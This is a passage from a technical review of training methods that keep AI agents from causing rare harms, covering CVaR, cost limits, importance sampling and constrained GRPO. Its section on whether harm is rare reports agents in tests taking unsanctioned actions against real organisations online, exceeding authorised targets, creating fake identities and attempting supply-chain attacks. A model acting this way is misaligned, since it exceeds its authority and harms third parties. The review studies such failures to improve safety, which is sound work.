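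Liu and colleagues' objective calculates CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt, then takes a plain average over prompts. This protects against an unlucky answer, but it gives no extra weight to a rare prompt for which nearly every answer is harmful, because all prompts count equally in the average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted procedure for choosing α. They recommend that operators restrict users to a tested range, since a user could select a high α to make the model less careful.

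### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) combine the third view with the first in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They keep a separate cost model and a Lagrange multiplier, but their limit applies to the distribution of costs. They start from first-order stochastic dominance, under which one policy's costs dominate another's if they are at least as high at every quantile, including the median and the 99th percentile. Training aims to make the original model's costs dominate the trained model's.

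Full dominance is hard to impose, so their method, RAD, measures the improvement instead:

improvement = ∫ w(q) × max( Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0 ) dq

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and w(q) is the weight the designer gives that quantile. The constraint requires an improvement of at least κ. It applies to the average cost if all quantiles have equal weight, and to CVaR if only the highest quantiles have weight. Other weights that rise with q give spectral risk measures. Training estimates the quantiles from sampled answers.

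The formula leaves out quantiles at which the new model is worse. With equal weights, a policy could lower the cost of 99% of answers by 11, raise the cost of the worst 1% by 1,000 and still meet a requirement of κ = 10. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no quantile with positive weight has a higher cost under the new model. They report that these increases typically approach zero as training converges.

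They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF. They used the cost model from training to judge which answers were safe. They also used GPT-4o-mini to pick the less harmful of two answers to requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. The table shows three of the weightings.

| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench, against Safe RLHF: won / tied / lost |
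|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

The CVaR version had the most safe answers and a lower tail risk than Safe RLHF, but a higher average cost. Limiting the tail therefore produced a different model from limiting the average. The advantage on HarmBench was small, and the shares won and lost had standard deviations of seven or eight points. The reward model scored Safe RLHF's answers higher than the CVaR version's more than half the time, whereas the exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

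### Web agents

Two papers from 2026 apply CVaR to agents that browse the web. In *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk*, Ma, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with budgets for page requests, delay and failures, each enforced by a Lagrange multiplier. They also penalise the CVaR of a failure loss, which covers events such as rejected forms and blocked access. They report results for 800 to 1,500 tasks on 30 to 70 website templates.

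| Training | Tasks completed | Cost per success | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 72.3% | 0.45 | 18.2% |
| Budgets | 74.8% | 0.43 | 16.1% |
| Budgets and failure limit | 77.1% | 0.38 | 14.4% |
| CVaR added | 80.5% | 0.32 | 12.5% |

If these results are reliable, controlling the tail made the agent both safer and more successful, but there are several reasons to doubt them. Ma and colleagues do not identify a language model, public benchmark or source code, or say how many runs they did. The policy they describe takes a few hundred numbers as input and chooses among 30 to 200 fixed actions, which resembles a conventional control network more than a language model. The request budget is 12 in the method description but 35 in the experiments. The failure penalty also differs between rows of the results, so the methods were not tested under the same conditions. Failures fall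 by 31% in the table but by 18% to 26% in the text. In the combined objective, reward, excess cost and CVaR of the loss all have the same sign, so maximising it as written would encourage failures.

The failures were common even on a generous reading, with rates between 5.3% and 19.6%. The risk levels were 10% and 20%, so the tail contained many examples to learn from.

*Dual-Constrained Agentic PPO for Web Agents Under Multi-Cost Budgets* (2026) is closer to the problem of rare harm, because it targets irreversible clicks, account deletion and unwanted payments. It combines a multiplier for each budget with a CVaR term on failures. It is a preprint marked as not peer reviewed, and its abstract recommends an evaluation on 1,200 to 1,800 tasks but reports no results. The design gives less weight to steps with high variance. This should steady training, but a step that occasionally deletes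 an account also has high variance, so this feature deserves a separate test.

### When ordinary failures fill the tail

The calculation that favoured the careful agent assumed that ordinary episodes all earn the same reward. More often, agents get 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing. The hurried agent fails one task in ten, so its failures more than fill the worst 5% of its episodes. Only one in 500 episodes in that tail is a disaster, and the rest are unfinished tasks.

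At a risk level of 5%, the hurried agent's CVaR is now about −0.20 and the careful agent's is 0. The careful agent still scores higher, but an agent that does nothing also scores 0. Finishing tasks doesn't raise an agent's CVaR until it finishes more than 95% of them. If failures have different scores, for example because a grader gives partial credit, nearly all the training signal goes into turning bad failures into better ones. Lowering the risk level to 0.01% would leave only disasters in the hurried agent's tail, but training would then run 10,000 episodes for each one it used.

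The natural reply is to apply CVaR to cost alone, as Chittepu and colleagues do, so that an unfinished task has a cost of zero and stays out of the tail. This creates another difficulty when harm is rare. Suppose cost is zero in every harmless episode, and harm occurs in a share p of episodes that is smaller than α. The worst share α then contains every harmful episode, and the others in it add nothing. The CVaR of the cost is therefore:

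CVaR(C) = E[C] / α

This is the average cost multiplied by a constant. A limit of 0.0002 on the CVaR at 5% is the same as a limit of 0.00001 on the average, which the owner of the two agents chose earlier. For harms rarer than the risk level α, a stricter limit on the average can therefore replace a CVaR limit on such a cost. The CVaR limit has a distinct effect when harm is more common than α, as with chatbots that often give unsafe answers, or when safe outcomes have negative costs that could offset harmful ones.

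### Errors in the labels

A tail objective also multiplies mistakes. Ni and Lai (2026) analyse the effect in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. In their setting, a person compares one episode with a fixed reference episode each time, and an adversary may reverse up to C of the K answers. A reversed answer distorts the estimated reward, which can change which episodes seem to be the worst. CVaR then weights those episodes by up to 1/α. Ni and Lai prove an upper limit on the total loss in CVaR from learning with such feedback. Apart from minor terms, it is proportional to:

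(d/κ) × √(K/α) + (d/κ) × (C/α)

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how clearly people's answers reflect differences in reward. The first term comes from ordinary uncertainty and the second from reversed answers. Moving from the average to a risk level of 5% multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the second by 20. These are worst-case bounds, so a typical mistake may do much less damage. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

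Ni and Lai propose giving less weight to comparisons about which the current reward estimate is very uncertain, because a false answer does the most damage there. This consistently reduced the loss in their experiments with four kinds of attack.

Their result concerns comparisons between episodes, but a monitor's false alarms cause a similar problem. In the partial-credit example, suppose the monitor mistakes the careful agent's checks for a disaster once in 10,000 episodes. This lowers the careful agent's average score by 0.01. At a risk level of 5%, it lowers the score by 0.20, from 0.80 to 0.60, which is below the hurried agent's 0.70 even though the hurried agent causes real disasters.

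## Fourth view: rare harms must first be made to appear in training

Cost limits, fixed penalties and tail objectives are different ways of weighting the episodes sampled in training. Supporters of the fourth view argue that the choice between them is secondary, because none of them can teach the agent about a harm that is missing from the sample. In a batch without a disaster, the multiplier λ, the penalty K and the tail weight 1/α all multiply a cost of zero, and the update depends only on how well the agent did its tasks. A critic can carry over what it learned from earlier batches, but this helps only if one of them contained a disaster. Supporters conclude that developers should first make the harm, or something close to it, occur often enough in training for the agent to learn from it.

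### How often training meets a disaster

The hurried agent wipes a database in one episode in 10,000. At that rate, a group of eight attempts contains a disaster 0.08% of the time, and a batch of 1,024 episodes about 10% of the time. In the other roughly 90% of batches, training would simply reward the hurried agent for finishing more tasks.

The signal also becomes rarer as the agent improves. If disasters occurred once in 100,000 episodes, the limit the owner set in the earlier example, only 1% of batches would contain one.

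Showing that an agent meets this limit takes even more episodes. If its true disaster rate is p, the chance of no disaster in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 episodes without a disaster. At ten minutes per episode, that is 50,000 hours, or about two days for 1,000 agents working in parallel. An agent whose true rate is half the limit would still fail this test 78% of the time. Further training changes the policy, so the developer must then repeat the test.

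### The curse of rarity

Developers of self-driving cars ran into this problem earlier. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and some commentators want automated vehicles to be up to 100 times safer. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the difficulty goes beyond collecting enough miles, because rare events also make learning noisy. Their argument concerns X, the contribution of one sample to the gradient:

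1. Divide all driving into ordinary situations and critical ones, which make up a small share ρ. Assume that the ordinary situations contribute nothing to the safety gradient on average.
2. The average of X over n samples is a correct estimate of the gradient, with variance Var(X)/n.
3. Now set the contribution of every ordinary sample to zero. The estimate is still correct, because those contributions averaged zero anyway, but their noise is gone.
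4. If X² is on average as large in ordinary situations as in critical ones, the variance of the second estimate is at most ρ times that of the first.

So if one sample in a million is critical, the ordinary samples make the variance at least a million times larger. The true gradient is also tiny because so few samples contribute to it, and the noise can easily hide it.

Liu and Feng expect the condition in step 4 to hold mainly early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random. For language-model agents, step 1 is more doubtful. The hurried agent's ordinary episodes contribute a great deal because they reward it for skipping checks, so they push the policy in the wrong direction as well as adding noise.

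If a batch of 1,024 episodes contains one disaster, it still contains only one after the algorithm discards the ordinary episodes, so the developer also needs a way to produce more critical samples.

Liu and Feng point out that training needs both crashes and near misses, in which the car avoids the crash, because the gradient depends on both rewards and penalties. For the two administrators, a near miss is an episode in which a check reveals that a command would run on the live database and the agent stops. Comparing it with an episode in which the agent skipped the check identifies the action to change. Liu and Feng add that the early part of a crash record, before any danger has arisen, may contain no useful information. Deciding which moments are critical is therefore itself a hard problem.

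### Importance sampling

The standard way to study a rare event is to sample from a modified system in which it is common, then correct for the modification. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of plain samples needed to estimate a probability μ with a relative error ε:

N > (1 − μ) / (μ × ε²)

For an error of 10%, this gives the same million episodes as before for the hurried agent's disasters, and 100 billion for an event with a probability of one in a billion. Importance sampling reduces the number in four steps:

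1. Build a version of the system, called the proposal, in which the event is common.
2. Run N episodes with the proposal.
3. Give each episode in which the event occurs a weight w = p/q, where p is its probability under the original system and q its probability under the proposal.
4. Add up the weights and divide by N.

Suppose a proposal wipes the database in half of its episodes and raises the probability of every route to the disaster by the same factor, 5,000. Each disaster then has a weight of 1/5,000 = 0.0002. About 50 of 100 episodes would end in disaster, giving an estimate of 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001. The relative error is about 10%, the same as for a million plain episodes.

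The equal factor is hard to achieve. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios for all its actions. The environment responds in the same way to both versions, so its probabilities cancel, as they do in the policy gradient. If the proposal makes each of 100 actions on some route to disaster 5% less likely, an episode that takes this route has a weight of about 170. Such episodes rarely appear in the sample, so the estimate is too low until one does, and then it jumps.

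The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original system, but building it requires the probability that the developer wants to estimate. Corso and colleagues train a proposal policy to approximate this ideal. In each round, they treat the worst few episodes as failures and train the policy towards them, making the threshold stricter over successive rounds until only real failures count. A single proposal tends to concentrate on one kind of failure, so they also combine several. They tested this on a controller that balances a pendulum.

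A proposal can also change the environment instead of the agent. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary to move a patch of lava in a small grid world, where the agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes. Their estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. The method needs a simulator whose randomness the developer can adjust. For an agent that uses tools, this could mean a simulated user or server that behaves awkwardly more often than a real one.

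Importance sampling makes rare events easier to measure, but it doesn't determine how heavily training should penalize them. If training weights each sampled disaster by p/q, the average update is the same as before, with less noise. A penalty of 100 would still leave the hurried agent with the higher score. If training leaves out the weights, disasters count for more than they would in deployment, which has the same effect as a larger penalty. Either way, the developer has to choose how much a disaster matters, so the objective is more important than supporters of the fourth view suggest.

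### Iterative unalignment

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply importance sampling to language models. Their proposal is a copy of the model that they train to make the event more likely, in effect undoing some of the original's alignment. The method works as follows:

1. The developer defines the event with a program that returns yes or no for each output.
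2. The developer also chooses a surrogate, a smoother score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. It guides training while the event is still too rare to observe.
3. The copy writes a batch of outputs, and an update raises the surrogate. A penalty discourages the copy from giving the next token very different probabilities from those of the original model.
4. The algorithm increases this penalty when the importance weights become too uneven, and reduces it when they become more even than necessary.
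5. After 300 updates, the copy writes a fresh set of outputs, and their weights give the estimate.

Without the penalty, the copy could learn one easy way to trigger the event and neglect the others, which would then have enormous weights.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in an output of up to 50 tokens, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Others required three tokens, or a high score from a profanity classifier. For the token events, they could check the estimates against the models' next-token probabilities, which give an accurate answer even when the token never appears.

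For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 outputs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the compute used to train the copy, the method reduced compute for events in this range by an average of more than 800-fold, at each of three output lengths and every level of accuracy shown. With Gemma-2 and ten-token outputs, the method needed about 1,400 outputs and plain sampling needed 135 million, although the method's errors were generally larger than with GPT-2 Small.

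The advantage depends on how rare the event is. The table shows events in which three words appear in a given order in a ten-token output from GPT-2 Small, again with 95% of estimates within a factor of ten.

| Words, in order | Probability | Outputs, plain sampling | Outputs, iterative unalignment | Saving in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |
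| the, was, people | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4× |
| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
| the, was, village | 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6× |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |

The second event is about as rare as the hurried agent's disasters, and for it the method used more than twice as much compute as plain sampling. In the single-token tests, training each copy took 38,400 outputs, while plain sampling needs about 30,000 to reach this accuracy for an event that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. If this pattern holds for agents, the method would save compute for harms much rarer than the hurried agent's.

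Nobody has yet shown that it holds. A surrogate for a single token is the probability of that token, but a wiped database can result from many sequences of commands. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a step that the disaster requires, such as the delete command. A surrogate that also covers harmless outputs mostly wastes samples, but one that misses a route to disaster can make the estimate far too low without any warning. The method also holds the prompt fixed, so it would not find a disaster caused by an unusual user task.

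Iterative unalignment estimates a risk but does not train a safer model. The harmful outputs it finds could still be useful in training, since they resemble outputs the original model would eventually produce. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

### Extrapolating from moderately bad outcomes

Extreme value theory estimates the size of the worst outcomes from less extreme ones. Insurers and hydrologists use it to estimate losses and floods beyond any on record. The peaks-over-threshold method fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which outcomes exceed a threshold u, which is set so that only a small share of outcomes exceed it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a higher ξ means very large losses are more likely.

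The fitted curve gives an estimate of CVaR far beyond the threshold:

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [ 1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ ]

Here, s is the share of outcomes beyond u, divided by the risk level. If ξ = 0, the formula becomes u + σ × (1 + ln s).

Suppose 5% of episodes have a loss above 10, and those losses exceed 10 by 4 on average. For the worst 0.1% of episodes, s is 50, and the estimated average loss is about 30 if ξ = 0 and about 52 if ξ = 0.4. A sample of 1,000 episodes contains only about 50 losses above the threshold for estimating the shape ξ, so the estimate can easily be wrong.

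*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) used this estimate to train neural networks. An earlier version of the method found the gradient by adjusting the policy's parameters one at a time, which is impractical for a network with many parameters. The new version calculates the whole gradient at once through the fitted curve, and uses ordinary CVaR if no threshold gives an acceptable fit.

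They tested it on a financial problem in which a small network trades a stock to offset losses from an option sold on it. The stock price occasionally jumps. Two networks learned to minimise CVaR at a risk level of 0.1%, one with ordinary CVaR and the other with the fitted curve. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, their results were almost the same. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%, the average loss was 17.49 with ordinary CVaR and 10.03 with the fitted curve, and the largest loss fell from 114 to 84. The fitted curve also did better on extreme paths with each of four training sets, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

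This approach works when disasters are larger versions of common, smaller losses, as in hedging. It might suit an agent that makes payments, because small overpayments could indicate how often to expect a large one. But a wiped database is not a larger version of a slow task, and if every episode has a cost of either 0 or 100, there are no moderately bad outcomes to extrapolate from.

### Charging attempts and near misses

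An agent often tries to do something harmful and fails, perhaps because it lacks permission or its command contains an error. Counting attempts as costs gives the agent more examples to learn from, and a blocked attempt does no damage.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured both attempted and completed violations in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger payments. When the task required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases in a version of the bank that blocked such transfers, and completed a violation in 41% of cases in a version that let them through. Counting only completed violations would therefore have understated the problem by half.

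The size of this gap is uncertain. The samples were small, and the paper gives 50 cases per condition in one place and 100 in another. It is also unclear why attempts would fail in a bank that blocked nothing. In one example, the model tried to send $2,000 at once in the version with blocking but split the payment in the version without it, so the two figures may reflect differences in behaviour as well as in success rates.

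Measuring attempts also makes a rare harm easier to estimate. Suppose an agent issues a dangerous command in 1% of episodes, and the command wipes live data 1% of the time. The overall rate is one in 10,000, but the developer can measure the two rates separately. About 10,000 episodes would contain 100 dangerous commands. If the sandbox can restore its state from just before each command, another 10,000 continuations from those points would produce about 100 data wipes. The combined estimate would have a relative error of about 14%. Plain sampling would need 500,000 episodes to match it.

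Training should penalize the agent for trying the dangerous command even when a guard blocks it. If training penalized only completed harm, a perfect guard would remove the penalty, and the agent would have no reason to stop trying. It might then cause the harm as soon as it ran without the guard.

### Tasks in which the temptation is common

Developers can also build tasks in which a shortcut is tempting and often harmful. OpenAI did this by having a simulated user make conflicting edits while a coding agent worked. In the hurried agent's case, suppose one training task in 20 has a test database beside a live one with almost the same name. An agent that skips its checks in such a task wipes the live database half the time.

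The hurried agent's disaster rate in training then rises from 0.01% to 2.5%, so a batch of 1,024 episodes contains about 26 disasters. The penalty needed for the careful agent to score higher falls from 1,000 to 0.10 / 0.025 = 4. This resembles the robust interpretation of CVaR, in which an opponent makes disasters more frequent, except that here the developer chooses which disasters to add and how many.

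Under standard GRPO, one task in 20 would not be enough. In a large group of attempts at one of these tasks, half careful and half hurried, a large penalty gives the hurried attempts an average advantage of about −0.58. Hurried attempts at ordinary tasks get +0.14, so the artificial tasks would have to make up about a fifth of the training set before training discouraged hurrying overall. Even then, the agent might learn to be careful only in tasks that resemble the artificial ones. A later section examines this problem.

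Such tasks let agents cause disasters during training, something earlier research on safe reinforcement learning tried to limit. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, removes most of this worry because the developer can quickly restore a wiped copy. This protection weakens when a task needs live websites or outside services. A sandbox also can only imitate the effect of a deceptive email on a person.

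### Is harm rare?

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that agents can behave harmfully much more often than the running example assumes. AISI (2026) reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of a cybersecurity exercise. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the 122 runs involved seven models, and 17 of the 19 actions came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions.

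The 8% figure is a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI had turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters and deliberately given the agents internet access, so no agent had to break out of a sandbox. According to OpenAI, the agents had also not been told explicitly how they could use the open internet, which AISI regards as a possible contributing cause.

AISI also said, in a technical report that Willison quotes, that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. A monitor that recorded only completed harm would have reported a rate of zero. If training counted attempts, about half of all groups of eight would contain at least one at this rate of attempts, and an ordinary penalty would apply often enough for the model to learn from it.

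Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0% of the time. A 0% result means little without the number of trials, since 100 trials without a violation rule out only rates above about 3%.

Socket also notes that OpenAI's system card describes independent evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, which target software that other programs depend on. Staying within the authorised target in one set of tests therefore did not guarantee that the model would behave as well in others.

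Harm can thus be common in a demanding test and rare in everyday work. OpenAI described GPT-5.6's accidental deletions of users' files as extremely rare, although the model often exceeded its authority in cybersecurity tests. This partly supports the fourth view, because developers can find conditions in which some harms occur often enough for training. But an agent that stops attacking outside targets in these tests may still delete a home folder by mistake.

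### Harms that nobody has defined

Critics of the fourth view reply that developers can only make a harm more common after defining it, so they cannot do this for harms they did not foresee. Iterative unalignment needs a program that recognises the event, importance sampling needs a rule for which episodes to count, and a developer has to think of a temptation before building a task around it.

Supporters can reduce this problem by defining harm by its result, whatever the agent did to cause it. For example, a program that compared the files outside the agent's working folder before and after each episode would have detected GPT-5.6's accidental deletions even if no one had foreseen how they would happen. Yang and colleagues suggest that their method could also reveal unexpected ways for a defined event to occur.

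The comparison would still miss an agent that left every file in place but emailed copies to a stranger. Cost limits, fixed penalties and CVaR would not help with that harm either, unless a monitor recorded it.

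## Does an automatically adjusted penalty do better than a fixed one?

Once constrained training settles, its multiplier is a constant weight on cost, like a fixed penalty. For the two administrators, that weight is 1,000 under either view. The first two views therefore differ mainly in how developers find the weight and whether it adjusts as the agent changes.

A developer using a fixed penalty has to guess a value, complete a training run, measure the harm and try again, whereas a multiplier is adjusted within a single run. If hurrying starts to earn more reward during training, the multiplier can also rise to keep the policy within the limit. When the best permitted policy is a mixture, such as hurrying in 10% of episodes, no fixed penalty per disaster makes that mixture the only optimal policy. Supporters of fixed penalties reply that adjusting the multiplier requires examples of the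 harm, and that its value can be wrong for a long time before training produces any.

Safe RLHF compared an automatically adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights, and the multiplier did better. The highest and lowest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still fell short of the multiplier. In theory, a weight fixed at the right multiplier should do as well, so either the right value lay between the weights tested or the way the multiplier changed during training helped. Harmful answers were common in that experiment, which makes it easy to search for the right multiplier.

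### Target rates for broken rules

Safe RLHF used PPO, but developers usually train agents with GRPO. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) add multipliers to GRPO. Each cost is 1 if an attempt broke a particular rule and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of attempts that broke the rule, so the designer can state each limit as a rate, such as 1%.

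The weights on the task reward and on all the costs add up to 1. When the agent breaks a rule too often, the multiplier for that rule rises, which reduces the other weights. One rule can dominate training if necessary, but no weight can grow without bound.

The obvious way to combine this with GRPO is to add everything up and then normalise. With task reward R, a single cost C, a multiplier λ and a reward weight of 1 − λ, the combined score is S = (1 − λ) × R − λ × C. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation σ(S). Girgis and colleagues show that the cost then has an effective weight of:

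λ × σ(C) / σ(S)

This is the weight on the standardised cost (the cost minus its group mean, divided by its standard deviation σ(C)). Because σ(S) depends on every weight and every signal, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights of the reward and all the other costs.

Two groups of eight attempts show how much the effective weight can differ from λ. In the first, all eight attempts finish the task and one breaks a rule. The combined scores differ only because of the cost, so the attempt that breaks the rule gets an advantage of −2.65 whether λ is 0.5 or 0.01. In the second, seven attempts finish and none of the eight breaks a rule. The combined scores differ only because of the reward, so the seven get +0.38 and the other gets −2.65, even if λ is 0.99 and the reward should hardly count.

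The repair, as in RLVP, is to standardise each signal first and then combine them:

A = (1 − λ) × Z(R) − λ × Z(C)

Z(R) and Z(C) are the standardised reward and cost. In the group where everyone finished, the offender now gets −1.32 at λ = 0.5 and −0.03 at λ = 0.01. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their version no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly, because it rescales each signal.

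### Grid, road and arithmetic

The simplest test was a 10 × 10 grid, in which an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The limit on each kind of violation was 1%. When the algorithm summed the signals before normalising them, both kinds of violation fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. When it normalised the signals before summing them, the agent used its allowance of violations, reached the goal more reliably and had less varied results across five runs.

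The order of the two operations also mattered when Girgis and colleagues tried fixed weights on the grid. When they summed first, even a weight of 0.01 on lava almost eliminated lava visits, but when they normalised first, the visits fell gradually as the weight rose.

The driving test used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark of real and synthetic traffic scenes, and a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that writes its planned path as text. The limits allowed up to 1% of attempts to cause a collision, leave the drivable area or drive in the wrong direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the car breaks a basic rule. The "informed" weights put 80% of the total on staying in the drivable area, because the starting model was weakest there.

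| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stayed in drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Fixed equal weights, summed first | 0.445 | 0.347 | 62.5% |
| Fixed equal weights, normalised first | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% |
| Fixed informed weights, summed first | 0.463 | 0.350 | 64.3% |
| Fixed informed weights, normalised first | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
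| Multipliers, summed first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Multipliers, normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

All four runs with fixed weights ended below the starting model. The agents learned to get further along the route but broke more rules. Automatically adjusted multipliers could respond to whichever rule was the problem at the time. In the version that normalised first, the agent got better at staying in the drivable area within about 1,000 steps. When collisions became more frequent at around step 2,500, the algorithm shifted weight to them, which fixed weights cannot do.

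The comparison still favors the multipliers, because Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights. They also report only one figure per method, with no spread across runs. Even the best version left the drivable area in 7% of real scenes, seven times its limit.

The third test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short solutions, and correctness was one of the limits. GDPO, the fixed-weight method, also normalises each signal first, which makes the comparison fairer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

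| Model size (parameters) | Target in training | GDPO | Multipliers, summed first | Multipliers, normalised first | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

The multipliers that normalised before summing beat GDPO at every model size, but those that summed before normalising beat it only at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, though, GDPO's solutions were half as long, so its weights had favoured brevity more, and a larger weight on correctness might have closed the gap. The models met their targets on the training problems but fell short on the test problems, so a limit that holds in training may not hold afterwards.

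Girgis and colleagues warn that it is hard to know which limits an agent can meet. If the agent can't meet one, that limit's multiplier can take weight away from the other objectives and stall progress on them. In all three tests, the agent broke the rules often enough for the algorithm to measure the violation rate.

### One harmful attempt in eight

Standardising the cost removes its scale, just as standard GRPO removes the scale of the reward. If one attempt in a group of eight causes harm, its standardised cost is 2.65, whether it misnamed a file (a cost of 1) or wiped a database (a cost of 1,000). If one attempt wipes a database and another in the same group misnames a file, the first gets 2.65 and the second gets −0.375, almost the same as the six harmless attempts. The standardised cost of a harmful attempt also shrinks as harm becomes more common. If two of the eight attempts cause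 equal harm, each gets 1.73.

With yes-or-no costs, only the limits can reflect how severe a failure is. A designer would need separate costs for misnamed files and wiped databases, with a far lower limit for the databases. The multiplier for databases would then have to become very large, which is possible in principle. In a group of eight that mixes hurried and careful attempts, the hurried ones gain about 0.25 more in standardised reward because they finish more tasks. One hurried attempt in 10,000 causes a disaster, which raises their average standardised cost by only about 0.0003, so the cost needs roughly 800 times the weight of the reward to offset the gain.

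This improves on subtracting a penalty from the reward in standard GRPO, where no penalty was large enough. But if the weights add up to 1, task reward keeps a weight of only about 0.001, and the agent learns almost nothing from groups with no violations. If task reward keeps a weight of 1 instead, the rare rollout that violates the constraint gets an advantage of around −2,000, and a single group can change the policy far too much.

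When a group contains no harm, the standardised cost is zero for all its members and only task reward counts. This is the case for all but about one in 1,250 of the hurried agent's groups.

### A multiplier with almost nothing to measure

The update to the multiplier λ depends on the average cost in each batch. Suppose a batch has 1,024 episodes and the owner's limit is one disaster per 100,000. With the plain update rule and a step size of 100,000, a clean batch lowers λ by 1, and a batch with one disaster raises it by about 97. If disasters happen exactly at the permitted rate, about one batch in 98 contains one, so the rises and falls cancel out on average.

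It is also slow. Starting from zero with the hurried agent, λ needs about 110 batches, or 114,000 episodes, to reach 1,000. Only about 11 disasters would occur in that time, and chance could easily make it 8 or 14. With a step size ten times larger, λ would reach 1,000 after one or two disasters, but each disaster would move it by nearly 1,000, enough to take the agent from ignoring disasters to preventing them. Most batches from a hurried policy contain no disasters, so λ falls after them just as it does after batches from a careful policy.

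Many implementations make this worse by using Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of its usual size. *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes this for PPO-Lagrangian. In a long stretch without disasters, every update is the same small number, and Adam divides it by its own size. λ therefore falls by the full learning rate per batch, whether the limit is one disaster in 1,000 episodes or one in 100,000. With Adam's usual settings, a disaster after several thousand clean batches would raise λ by only about 20 times the fall from one clean batch, instead of 97 times. The distortion mostly disappears if disasters are frequent enough to keep the running estimate steady. Girgis and colleagues also used Adam for the multipliers on the grid and the mathematics problems, but violations there were frequent, so this hardly matters.

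Developers could also update the multiplier, λ, using a signal other than cost. Tetteh and Fleming tried this in simulated driving, where the cost appears only at the moment of collision. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, to compare each frame with phrases such as a car being about to crash, and added the average score to the multiplier's update. Over 8,572 updates, the score never reversed the direction of a change, and removing it would have altered λ by at most 0.00036 in any run. They had given the score very little weight, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from a stronger signal. But in the racing task where they checked, the scores did not rise before a collision, so they gave no warning. Even if they had, averaging over a whole batch of driving would have discarded the timing, and a warning score used this way mainly shifts the effective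 cost limit.

### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that developers should drop the multiplier. Their complaint is that guarantees for the alternating updates apply to an average over all the policies produced during training, and nobody can usefully average the weights of large models. They use a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the limit:

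maximise J(π) − λ × max(C(π) − d, 0)

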